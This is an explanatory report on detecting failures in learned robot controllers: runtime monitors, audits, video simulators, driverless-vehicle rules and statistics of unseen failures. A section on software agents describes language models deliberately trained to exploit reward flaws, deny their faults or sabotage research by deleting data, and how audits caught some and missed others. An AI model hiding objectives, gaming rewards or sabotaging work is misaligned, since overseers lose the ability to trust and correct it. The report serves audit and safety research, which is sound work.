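Activations are the numbers a neural network calculates between its input and its output. *SAFE* (2025) reports that when a robot policy was failing, its activations moved into much the same region whatever the task. In one run, they entered this "failure zone" when the robot dropped a pot.

The SAFE monitor is a small network trained on the controller's activations from successful and failed runs. In simulation, two versions had an average AUROC of 81 to 82 per cent on tasks used in training and 77 to 78 per cent on other tasks, where the best alternative reached 74 per cent.

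Park and colleagues argue that SAFE learns from misleading labels because it treats every moment of a failed run as part of the failure, even if the robot grasped a carrot perfectly and only later missed the bowl. Their method requires only that the highest suspicion score in a failed run exceed the highest in a successful one. It also finds the point where the score rises fastest and pushes later scores above earlier ones.

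A monitor's score on one set of tasks is a poor guide to its score on another. When a real robot moved cubes, SAFE's balanced accuracy was 99 per cent on tasks used in training and 80 per cent on others, while the monitor it was compared with fell only from 97 to 91 per cent. On kitchen tasks, SAFE did better on tasks not used in training, scoring 88 per cent against 78 per cent on those that were.

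Activations are also useful without examples of failure. Seligmann and colleagues measured how far activations were from their average in the training data, relative to their usual spread. They tested this signal and the plan comparison, separately and together, on six real tasks, with about 80 runs each for two policies. Each signal did well on different tasks, and the combination was the most reliable overall. But on one block task, the plan comparison alone scored 0.95 on a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, and adding the activations reduced this to 0.81.

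### Requiring two warnings or one

Sentinel raises an alarm if either of its parts does. FIPER, the monitor that Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) present in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, usually requires two warnings at once. One is that the observations are unfamiliar, as measured by RND, and the other is that the policy's sampled plans are scattered instead of clustered around a few clear options. The team tested FIPER in three simulated and two real environments.

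| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both warnings | Conformal, varying with time | 72% | 16% |
| Both warnings | Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% |
| Both warnings | Simple, varying with time | 91% | 35% |
| Either warning | Conformal, varying with time | 98% | 82% |
| Either warning | Conformal, constant | 93% | 57% |
| Either warning | Simple, varying with time | 100% | 95% |

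Römer and colleagues prefer the third row because it has the best balance of accuracy and speed, but their guarantee on false alarms doesn't apply to the simple threshold. Even with both warnings and a conformal threshold, false-alarm rates exceeded the 1 to 10 per cent they had set the monitor to allow. One likely reason is that they had deliberately changed the conditions in many runs, for example by altering the blocks or twisting the rope that the robot had to fold.

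They also state that the guarantee concerns successes, not failures, and that a guarantee for failures would require examples of them.

### Predicting what the next move will do

An arm can look perfectly normal just before a movement that knocks over a stack of plates. Liu and colleagues' monitor, ReAP, tries to judge the movement in advance:

1. A network converts the current camera images into a compact description of the scene and estimates the present risk.
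2. A second network takes this description and the policy's planned movements, and predicts the description that will follow.
3. The monitor estimates the risk of the predicted scene in the same way and raises an alarm if either risk exceeds its threshold.

The researchers trained both networks on successful and failed runs. To check that the predictions depended on the planned movements, they replaced those movements with ones from another run of the same task, and the monitor performed worse.

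They measured performance with a *balanced time-weighted accuracy*, which also rewards early alarms:

$$\text{bTWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{detected}}\left(1 - \frac{t_i}{T_i}\right) + \frac{N_{\text{quiet}}}{N_{\text{succ}}}\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is the time of the first alarm in a detected failure, $T_i$ is the length of that run, and $N_{\text{quiet}}$ is the number of successful runs without an alarm. A monitor scores 0.75 if it detects every failure halfway through the run and raises no false alarms, and 0.5 if it never raises an alarm.

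The table gives this score and then the balanced accuracy for three tasks on a real robot. Every monitor was tested on the same recorded runs. ACCEL measures uncertainty in how the policy generates its plans.

| Monitor | Trained on failures | Fold cloth | Stack plates | Pick cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | No | 0.54, 61% | 0.60, 72% | 0.52, 55% |
| ACCEL | No | 0.58, 64% | 0.41, 52% | 0.45, 53% |
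| RND | No | 0.57, 66% | 0.60, 72% | 0.61, 70% |
| logpZO | No | 0.54, 65% | 0.75, 89% | 0.55, 63% |
| FIPER | No | 0.51, 51% | 0.67, 76% | 0.67, 80% |
| SAFE | Yes | 0.62, 69% | 0.80, 89% | 0.57, 68% |
| ReAP | Yes | 0.60, 71% | 0.82, 90% | 0.72, 80% |

ReAP did best overall, although SAFE had a better time-weighted score on folding cloth. Averaged over the three tasks, balanced accuracy was 80 per cent for ReAP, 75 per cent for SAFE and 73 per cent for logpZO, the best of the monitors that need no failures for training. Training on failures gave only a small advantage, even though ReAP had learned from failures of the same policy on the same task.

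### Kinds of failure missing from training

The most useful test for unanticipated failures would leave one kind of failure out of training and check whether the monitor still detects it. The main tests of SAFE and of Park and colleagues' monitor leave out tasks instead. A monitor trained on missed grasps of a can will probably recognise a missed grasp of a mug, because the scenario is new but the kind of failure is familiar. It may not recognise a failure in which the arm picks up the mug correctly but spills the coffee.

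FAIL-Detect, FIPER, Sentinel and VLA-FAIL do not learn from examples of failure, so every kind of failure in their tests is new to them. This makes their detection rates better evidence about unanticipated failures than the rates of monitors that do learn from failures, even where they are lower. The rates may still be too high, because the researchers chose which changes would provoke the failures. Römer and colleagues also chose the type of threshold and the number of recent steps to count based on what worked best across their test environments.

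These monitors depend on someone's definition of success. If an arm knocks over a glass in half of the calibration runs and nobody counts that as a failure, the calibrated threshold will classify knocking over a glass as normal.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) published data that would suit the missing experiment. They labelled 3,180 runs and sorted the failures into ten kinds. Someone could train a monitor on nine kinds and test it on the tenth, then repeat this for each kind. Their own monitor, VLA-TuG, predicts the kind of failure so that the robot can choose a suitable correction. It has to pick one of the ten, so it would mislabel a new kind of failure.

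### When most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor detects 90 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of successful runs. If 1 run in 100 fails, 10,000 runs contain 100 failures, and the monitor detects 90 of them. It also raises 495 false alarms in the 9,900 successful runs. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, about 15 per cent, are real.

In general, if $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $r$ the detection rate and $q$ the false-alarm rate,

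$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + q\,(1-p)}$$

If 1 run in 10,000 fails, only about 0.2 per cent of the monitor's alarms are real. Experiments rarely reveal this problem because they include so many failures. If half the runs failed, as in Sentinel's chair test, 95 per cent of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

A conformal threshold is easy to misread for this reason. *SAFE* describes an alarm as declaring a failure "with nominal confidence" $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted false-alarm rate. In the first example, with $\alpha$ at 5 per cent, the probability that a run is failing when the alarm sounds is 15 per cent, not the 95 per cent this wording suggests.

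If 1 run in 10,000 fails, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009 per cent for half of the alarms to be real. A conformal threshold could guarantee that rate only with more than 11,000 successful calibration runs, whereas the robot experiments typically used between 10 and 50.

How much false alarms matter depends on the response. If a robot arm only pauses for two seconds and plans again, false alarms in 5 per cent of its runs do little harm. But if each alarm calls a person, a million runs with 100 failures would produce about 50,000 calls, only 90 of them for real failures. Staff would soon learn to dismiss the calls. People can also make mistakes without so many false alarms. In one case, a remote agent wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

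False alarms are less of a problem when engineers use a monitor to choose recordings for later review, because nobody has to react in seconds and a program can first group similar cases. Xu and colleagues suggest examining the moments around each alarm to identify what went wrong.

### Late alarms and missing fallbacks

An alarm that comes after the damage can still help find a fault, but it can't prevent the damage. In Xu and colleagues' simulated tests, the detector STAC usually raised its alarm only after a successful run would have finished, so a simple timer would have been about as useful. Römer and colleagues found that scores summed over the whole run detect failures mainly because failed runs last longer. Counting only recent steps gave earlier warnings.

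An alarm may come early relative to the run's length and still be too late. If a glass breaks a third of the way through a run, an alarm at the halfway point earns a good time-weighted score. Some of SAFE's alarms on a real robot came after the object had slipped out of the gripper.

Podolinsky and colleagues address this by marking the moment when each failure became apparent, and training their monitor only on what came before. This improved early detection on new tasks by up to 30 per cent over the strongest learned alternative. They also use failed runs to calibrate the threshold, so that their guarantee covers early detection as well as false alarms:

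$$P(\text{false-alarm rate} \le \alpha \ \text{ and } \ \text{early detection rate} \ge \beta) \ge 1 - \delta$$

An engineer chooses all three numbers. Under familiar conditions, the method met both targets every time it certified a threshold. On new tasks, it met the false-alarm target in only 40 to 86 per cent of cases, though the alternatives met it in at most 21 per cent. The detection guarantee covers only failures like those in the calibration data, so engineers can't rely on it for new kinds of failure.

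A timely alarm helps only if the system can respond safely. Freezing is usually safe for a robot arm above a table. But a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride falls over, and a car that stops on a freeway may be hit from behind. In San Francisco, the robotaxis' cautious response was the failure, because they stopped in the way of fire crews.

Few of these experiments test a response to the alarm. On the real robot, Liu and colleagues only recorded ReAP's alarms and let the arm continue. Podolinsky and colleagues used alarms to trigger adjustments to the policy and report that this improved its success rate. Better alarms don't guarantee a higher success rate, because interrupting a run that would have succeeded can make it fail.

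### Confident failures that look normal

The hardest failures to detect are the ones where the controller appears to be doing well. For example, a monitor that relied on KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning would have raised no alarm for most of a game that KataGo lost to the ring attack. Likewise, when a robotaxi blocks a fire engine, its sensors may show a familiar street, its plan to stay put may be steady, and its activations may resemble those during a safe stop.

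A vision-language model can catch some of these failures, as one did in Sentinel, because it compares the scene with a description of the task. But a description of a taxi ride is unlikely to mention fire crews, so the model could miss a failure that involves them.

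## What does a behavioural audit of a learned controller involve?

In a behavioural audit, people or tools independent of the designers plan which situations to examine. They watch some of the runs whether or not anything raised an alarm, because a runtime monitor can miss a failure that looks like normal operation. Researchers have tried parts of this procedure on robot arms and on software agents. Auditors' success rates ranged from 13 to 100 per cent in tests where the researchers had planted flaws.

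### Auditing a warehouse robot arm

Suppose a learned policy controls an arm that picks parcels out of a bin and puts them on a conveyor belt. An audit could have eight steps (the numbers are illustrative):

1. *Fix the scope and the access.* The auditors write down the software version, the operating domain (parcels up to 5 kg, indoor light, people nearby) and the failures they will look for, including "anything a warehouse worker would object to". They also agree with the maker whether they may run the arm with their own parcels, search the training data or read the network's activations.
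2. *Collect scenarios from several independent sources.* Incident records, packing staff, a hazard analysis such as STPA and an automated search will each suggest different ones. Staff might mention that parcels arrive wet when it rains, which may never have occurred to the engineers.
3. *Vary the conditions systematically.* Five conditions with four settings each, such as parcel size, wrapping and lighting, give 1,024 combinations. A well-chosen set of 16 contains every possible pair of settings. It contains only a quarter of the combinations of three, so the auditors add some random ones.
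4. *Record whole runs.* A badly placed parcel may fall off the belt ten seconds after the arm has passed its success check.
5. *Review a random sample as well as the alarms.* If the auditors run each of the 16 combinations 20 times, they have 320 recordings. They might watch the 40 that set off an alarm and 60 of the others.
6. *Compare the new version with the previous one* on the same parcels in the same positions.
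7. *Report misses and false findings.* The maker secretly trains 12 faulty copies of the policy, including one that squeezes blue parcels too hard. If the auditors identify nine, they report a miss rate of 25 per cent for flaws of this sort, along with the number of faults they reported that were not real.
8. *Repeat the audit after every change*, with some new scenarios, because engineers may have trained the arm on the old ones.

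The third step is slow on a real robot. At two minutes each, 320 runs take almost 11 hours, and the comparison in step six doubles that. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to predict which runs are worth doing.

### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tried to find a robot arm's weaknesses without setting up the difficult conditions. Their program, RoboART, works as follows:

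1. An image-editing model alters photographs from ordinary runs, for example by turning the light blue or adding a person beside the table. A vision-language model discards edits that did not come out as requested.
2. The policy processes each edited photograph, and the program measures how far the resulting activations are from those for familiar photographs.
3. The program counts the share of edited photographs, $\alpha$, that exceed a threshold of unfamiliarity, and predicts a success rate of $1 - \alpha$.

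The program uses the threshold to predict failure from unfamiliarity. The arm normally succeeded in about 65 per cent of attempts, so the researchers set the threshold at a level that about 35 per cent of ordinary photographs exceed. If 90 per cent of the photographs with a different table height exceed it, the program predicts a success rate of 10 per cent.

The researchers checked the predictions in more than 500 attempts on a real robot arm, using two policies and 12 changed conditions. Some results were hard to guess. One policy's success rate fell from about 65 to about 10 per cent when they changed the height of the table, but barely changed when a person stood near it. RoboART correctly predicted that the table height would matter far more.

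Its predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. With only 20 or so attempts per condition, chance alone could make perfect predictions look wrong by up to about 9 points on average, so the 10-point error is about as low as this experiment could have shown.

The predictions also helped improve the arm. The researchers collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions that RoboART rated worst, and retrained one of the policies. It then succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions, and two to five times as often under other lights and backgrounds, for which they had collected no new demonstrations.

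Majumdar and colleagues point out that the method can't reveal a weakness that doesn't show in a photograph. For example, a parcel of books may look like a parcel of pillows. The method also examines only the first moment of a run, so an auditor can't use it to find out whether the arm will drop the parcel or pick up the wrong one. People still choose which conditions to edit in. The method is best suited to deciding which conditions to set up first on the real arm.

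### Testing robots in generated video

A learned video simulator can show how a run unfolds. It is a neural network that takes the current camera images and the robot's planned movements and generates the images that would follow. The policy then responds to those images, which closes the loop without a robot or a hand-built simulator.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues adapted Google's video model Veo 2 to simulate a two-armed robot. They checked its predictions for eight versions of a policy on five tasks against more than 1,600 real runs. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. For the best version, it predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce performance most, followed by new backgrounds and then stray toys.

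The team also used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour, by editing hazards into the starting images. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The team then set up both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. The tests revealed new scenarios but not new kinds of harm, because the team had asked for scenes that contained a hazard. They found the problems without having to model a laptop, scissors or a hand in a physics simulator, or put a person at risk.

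Each run lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere, particularly when the gripper was touching something.

Other groups have also found that average performance in simulation agrees well with real performance. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations with real-robot results on four tasks, though the simulated success rates were slightly too high. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard of real-world results for eight policies, after only 100 hours of computing on one graphics processor.

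The agreement is weaker in more varied surroundings. In *PolaRiS* (2025), a video model clearly misranked policies across a range of real scenes, while a simulation reconstructed from those scenes ranked the policies accurately. The experiments are also another reason to distrust the LIBERO tasks. Nearly all the policies scored between 90 and 95 per cent on those tasks, but their performance on real robots ranged from poor to very good.

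Even a perfect ranking would not be enough for an audit, because success rates can match when the causes of failure differ. Suppose an arm fails in 20 of 100 real runs because it drops the parcel, and in 20 of 100 generated video runs because it reaches for the wrong one. The success rates are the same, but an engineer who relied on the generated video would try to fix the wrong fault.

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared runs generated by seven video simulators with 5,000 runs in a conventional simulator, across 20 two-armed tasks. They sorted failures into planning errors (the wrong object or order) and execution errors (the right plan carried out badly). The frequencies of these errors in the generated runs differed from those in the conventional simulator by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, depending on the video simulator. All seven, including the one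 that best tracked overall success rates, were also poor at showing which policies fail at which stage of a task.

In the third test, which is the most relevant to unanticipated failures, the researchers looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving an object, that sharply reduced a policy's success, and checked whether the video simulators showed the same drop. The simulators understated the drop in 95 per cent of cases. For example, if moving a bin by a few centimetres cuts an arm's success rate from 90 to 20 per cent, an auditor who relies on generated video may see a fall to only 70 per cent and not investigate further.

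One cause is that video models tend to show tasks going well. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes existing simulators that showed the task being completed after the robot had failed to grasp the object. Further training of the video model reduced the average error in success rates, relative to a conventional simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

As with a conventional simulator, then, a failure in generated video is a good lead, but a clean result is weak evidence.

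### Looking for planted flaws in software agents

A software agent is also a learned controller. It reads files and runs commands, and the result of each command changes what it reads next. Auditors can easily run thousands of tests on an agent, but they have far more conditions to vary because its behaviour may depend on anything a user might write.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues secretly trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, then asked four teams of human auditors to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The fourth team, which could only query the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

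People can take such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI auditors that start fresh each time. One of them investigated the same model by chatting with it, searching its training data and examining its activations. It found the model's hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It often failed because it stuck with an early guess. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Anthropic had used this model while developing the auditor, so the results may be better than they would be on another model.

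A second auditor held hundreds of conversations at once and found seven of the ten behaviours planted in other models. It did this by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to review.

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which an auditor model simulates a situation for the model under test and a judge model scores the transcript for bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. The UK's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep the tool independent of any AI company.

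In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two models without this training. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who did not know which model was which had two hours to examine the results, and he identified all five correctly.

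Petri's summary reports and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. Its scores for individual transcripts were almost always right, but combining them hid the evidence. If 20 of 2,000 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is 2.08. All five models also misbehaved in minor ways, which made such a small increase in the average hard to notice. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

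This is good evidence for the fifth step of the procedure, in which people watch runs themselves, but it is an easy case because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage from an audit.

### Which tools help an auditor

*AuditBench* provides a harder and much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or agreeing with users who are wrong, and trained each into a language model in four ways. They also trained the resulting 56 models not to admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI auditor investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and each investigation counted as a success if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right.

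| What the auditor could use besides ordinary chat | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Openings of the model's replies, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Simulated user messages, sampled with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text for the model to continue outside a conversation, written by a helper model | 58.0% |

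The last three tools worked well mainly because the helper model generated many varied prompts. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, the same techniques were no better than chat. The auditor never asked the model to continue a text in two thirds of the runs where it could have. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably make better use of its tools.

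More access did not always help. Tools that read or change activations helped on some of the easier models but did slightly worse than plain chat on the harder ones. Trying to make the models more honest hurt the audits because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them. Anthropic had earlier found that examining activations and searching the training data were key to uncovering the hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' model. The two results are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the *AuditBench* auditor had no tool for searching training data.

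Most of these planted behaviours appear in conversation, so the percentages are only a rough guide to agents that act over many steps. They are also a poor measure of false findings, because an auditor could make nine wrong guesses out of ten and still succeed.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) counted false findings. Their models are not controllers, since they only predict whether stroke patients will die or need care, but the test is unusually careful. Liu and Yang planted one flaw, such as a reversed effect of age, in each of 24 models and mixed these with eight clean ones. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times using only its predictions.

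The audits found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 cases and nearly always listed it first. Audits of flawed models also listed an average of 10 other problems, and audits of clean models listed an average of 17. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 per cent failed. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, but 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model.

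Warehouse staff who received 17 false warnings about a robot arm would soon stop reading them. Liu and Yang suggest having a program test each reported problem on the model before a person sees the report. This is easy for a prediction model but slower for a robot arm, because someone has to run the arm again.

### What planted flaws can measure

An audit of an ordinary controller doesn't reveal what share of the faults it missed, because nobody knows how many there were. Planting a known number of flaws makes it possible to estimate the miss rate, but the estimate is rough unless there are many flaws. Anthropic's second auditor found seven of ten behaviours, so its true miss rate for such behaviours could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Repeating the audit on the same flaws doesn't necessarily improve the estimate. In Liu and Yang's experiment, the three audits of each model always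 agreed on whether the flaw was there, so 72 audits gave no more information about the miss rate than 24 would have.

Natural flaws may be harder to find, for several reasons:

- People can plant only the flaws they can imagine, so none of these is truly unanticipated.
- Planting leaves traces. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of it, whereas a natural flaw may be more spread out. The training method alone moved the average success rate in their tests from 51 per cent for the easiest group of models to 22 per cent for the hardest.
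- Planted flaws tend to be large. The only flaw that Liu and Yang's auditor missed was the smallest reversed effect.
- The auditor may know what sort of flaw to look for. Liu and Yang's instructions named the three kinds, and a simple script written to look for those kinds found all 24.

Some planted flaws are harder to find than natural ones. The models in *AuditBench* were trained to deny their flaws, whereas a robot arm that crushes parcels has had no such training. A planted flaw may also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models and found that only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour, meaning that they showed it in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it and much more often than an ordinary model did. Failing to find a behaviour that hardly ever occurs does not mean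 that an auditor has done badly.

The miss rate for planted flaws probably understates the miss rate for natural ones, but it is very useful for comparing audit methods. None of the robot experiments above used planted flaws. They measured how well each method predicts success rates, and nobody knows what share of the failure classes the method would find.

### What makers of driverless vehicles have to show

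UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, calls for the maker to produce a *safety case*. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The third edition, published in March 2023, is the most recent in ANSI's listing of *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023).

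For the warehouse arm, the main claim in such an argument might be that the arm doesn't injure people. Smaller claims, each backed by test results, would support it, for example that the arm stops when a hand enters the bin. An assessor could object that nobody had tested gloved hands. Koopman, who led the standard's development, told Underwriters Laboratories that a safety case offers flexibility while the technology is changing quickly.

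The United Nations has adopted rules based on the same idea. On 24 June 2026, its forum for vehicle regulations approved the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes this regulation, UN Regulation No. 185, as covering the approval of cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles. The forum adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation at the same time.

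The rules require a maker to do five main things:

- run a safety management system, covering the vehicle's whole life, that outsiders audit
- test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and show that the test methods are credible
- submit a safety case
- fit each vehicle with a recorder for safety-relevant data
- monitor vehicles in service and report critical and significant occurrences

Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This is sensible for unanticipated failures, because a fixed list of tests can cover only failures that someone has anticipated. But an audit of a management system examines the company, so auditors could confirm that a maker has a good procedure for investigating incidents without watching the vehicle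 drive.

In-service reporting is the part most likely to reveal new kinds of harm, but this depends on how "significant occurrence" is defined. If the definition required a collision or an injury, a robotaxi that blocked a fire engine would not appear in the reports.

The rules are still changing. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, the working group plans to improve in-service reporting and the safety case. Its plans also list remote assistance as a subject that the first versions of the rules do not address. This gap is significant because a remote agent's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a loading school bus in January 2026. The motoring federation FIA welcomes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but considers them the beginning of a framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

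### Do audits turn into checklists?

Critics worry that auditors will work through a standard list and look no further. UL 4600 is worded to prevent this. GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* quotes it as saying that its requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient, and that its lists of considerations are not exhaustive. Design teams are expected to add their own. However, an assessor who can easily check that a team has covered every listed point will still find it hard to tell whether the team has thought hard enough about what to add.

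*AuditBench* gives some evidence that lists narrow an auditor's attention. Petri's standard scenarios are mostly about high-stakes sabotage. Auditors who received its transcripts asked the model about a third as many questions of their own as those who started with nothing, and half of these auditors used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri. Auditors with the transcripts identified a model's excessive concern for animals in 37 of 64 attempts, while those without them identified it in 60.

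The same transcripts also helped auditors notice that a model deferred to users who were wrong. Auditors who had the transcripts noticed this in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for auditors without them. A list is therefore worth having, but not all auditors should start from it. Some could explore the controller and write down their suspicions before they open the list. This would take little extra work, and comparing the two groups' findings would show how much the list had left out.

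### Do auditors depend too much on the maker?

The maker of a controller often owns the only good simulator for testing it, so an audit that relies on that simulator will miss whatever the maker forgot to include. Choromanski and colleagues tested Google's robot policies in Google's video model, and their results were convincing mainly because they also ran the policies on the real robot.

The UN rules therefore require makers to show that their virtual tests are credible. Auditors can also check a simulator by picking some runs at random and repeating them on hardware. This will expose a bad simulator but can't rule out rare errors. If 60 runs all turn out the same on the real arm, the simulator could still be wrong in 5 per cent of runs, and the failures that matter may be among them. The sample also can't include wet parcels if the simulator has none.

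Refusing the maker's help would make audits worse, though. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor the instructions, tool descriptions and code that a software agent has in real use. The average score on their measure of how hard it is to tell a test from real use rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. The agents cheated about as often as before, so the added realism did not change the main result in this case, but an auditor can only know that after trying it.

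Auditors should therefore use the maker's materials but choose the tests themselves. For the warehouse arm, they need access to the simulator and incident logs, and permission to test it with parcels the maker has never seen.

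## How can one tell what remains undetected?

An auditor who has stopped finding faults in a warehouse robot arm still has to tell its owner how much risk is left. Statistics can put an upper limit on how often the arm fails and suggest how many classes of failure nobody has seen yet. A mathematical proof can rule out one specified failure. These results hold only under conditions that are easy to overlook, and none of them covers a harm that the auditor would not recognise.

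### What 3,000 clean runs show

Suppose the arm completes $n$ runs and nobody sees a failure. If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a robot arm completes n runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean runs the limit is 0.1 per cent, since an arm that failed more often than that would produce a clean record less than one time in 20. In a warehouse that handles 100,000 parcels a day, a limit of 0.1 per cent still allows up to 100 failures a day.

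A single failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, so the testers would need 4,700 runs to get back to 0.1 per cent. If they repair the fault, they can't delete the failed run and keep the 2,999 clean ones, because those runs tested a different version of the policy.

The limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. If all the runs took place in dry weather, they show nothing about wet parcels. The runs also have to be independent. If the testers used 30 arrangements of parcels 100 times each, and the arrangement largely determines whether the arm fails, they have in effect done 30 tests. They can conclude only that the arm fails on fewer than about 10 per cent of arrangements.

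Reviewers also have to recognise the failures. If they notice only a share $d$ of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ runs with no failures noticed becomes $3/(dn)$, which is 0.2 per cent for 3,000 runs when $d$ is one half. A collision check does not detect blocked fire engines, so $d$ is zero for that failure and the runs give no limit on its rate.

### Why driving alone can't show very low rates

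*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Its benchmark is the death rate for American drivers in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles needed at 95 per cent confidence.

| What the driving has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
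|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no such event happens | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate to within 20 per cent, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 per cent below the human one, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from the same formula, 3 divided by the death rate per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5 per cent safer than people, demonstrating it would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers also need other methods, such as simulation, and that some uncertainty would remain even then.

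Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes the need for billions of miles. For a goal of no fatal crashes, he calculates that millions are enough for fleets in California, the United States and China, but that Sweden would need 1.9 billion because its roads are already so safe. Kalra and Paddock's figure for driving without a death is also in the millions, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Their estimate of billions applies to cars that sometimes kill people, which is the more realistic case.

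Driving is a good way to measure how often common events occur. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. That many crashes let us estimate the rate to within about 25 per cent.

Fleets have also grown much larger since 2016. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the first row of the table. Its published figures imply about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Yet Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes.

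That record combines every software release so far and compares only surface streets, so it leaves out the freeways where Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes. A new release starts with no miles of its own. At an assumed 5 million miles a week, it would need 55 weeks to drive 275 million miles without a death, but Waymo replaced the software that governs stopping for school buses after about three months. Waymo accepts that the record does not establish whether a new release is safe, and uses pre-release tests and a safety case to assess this.

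### Will the next failure belong to a new class?

A low failure rate doesn't show whether engineers know what causes the failures that remain. Say a simulated arm fails 40 times, reviewers sort the failures into classes, and 12 of the classes contain only one failure. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which grew out of Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking and was published by his colleague I. J. Good, gives the chance that the next failure will belong to a class nobody has seen:

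$$P(\text{new class}) \approx \frac{\text{classes seen once}}{\text{all failures seen}} = \frac{12}{40} = 30\%$$

This works because, when the 40 failures are placed in random order, the last one is new only if no other failure belongs to its class. That is true of 12 of the 40.

The estimate is rough because there are so few failures. If five of the other classes contain two failures each, a standard formula gives a 95 per cent range of about 9 to 51 per cent.

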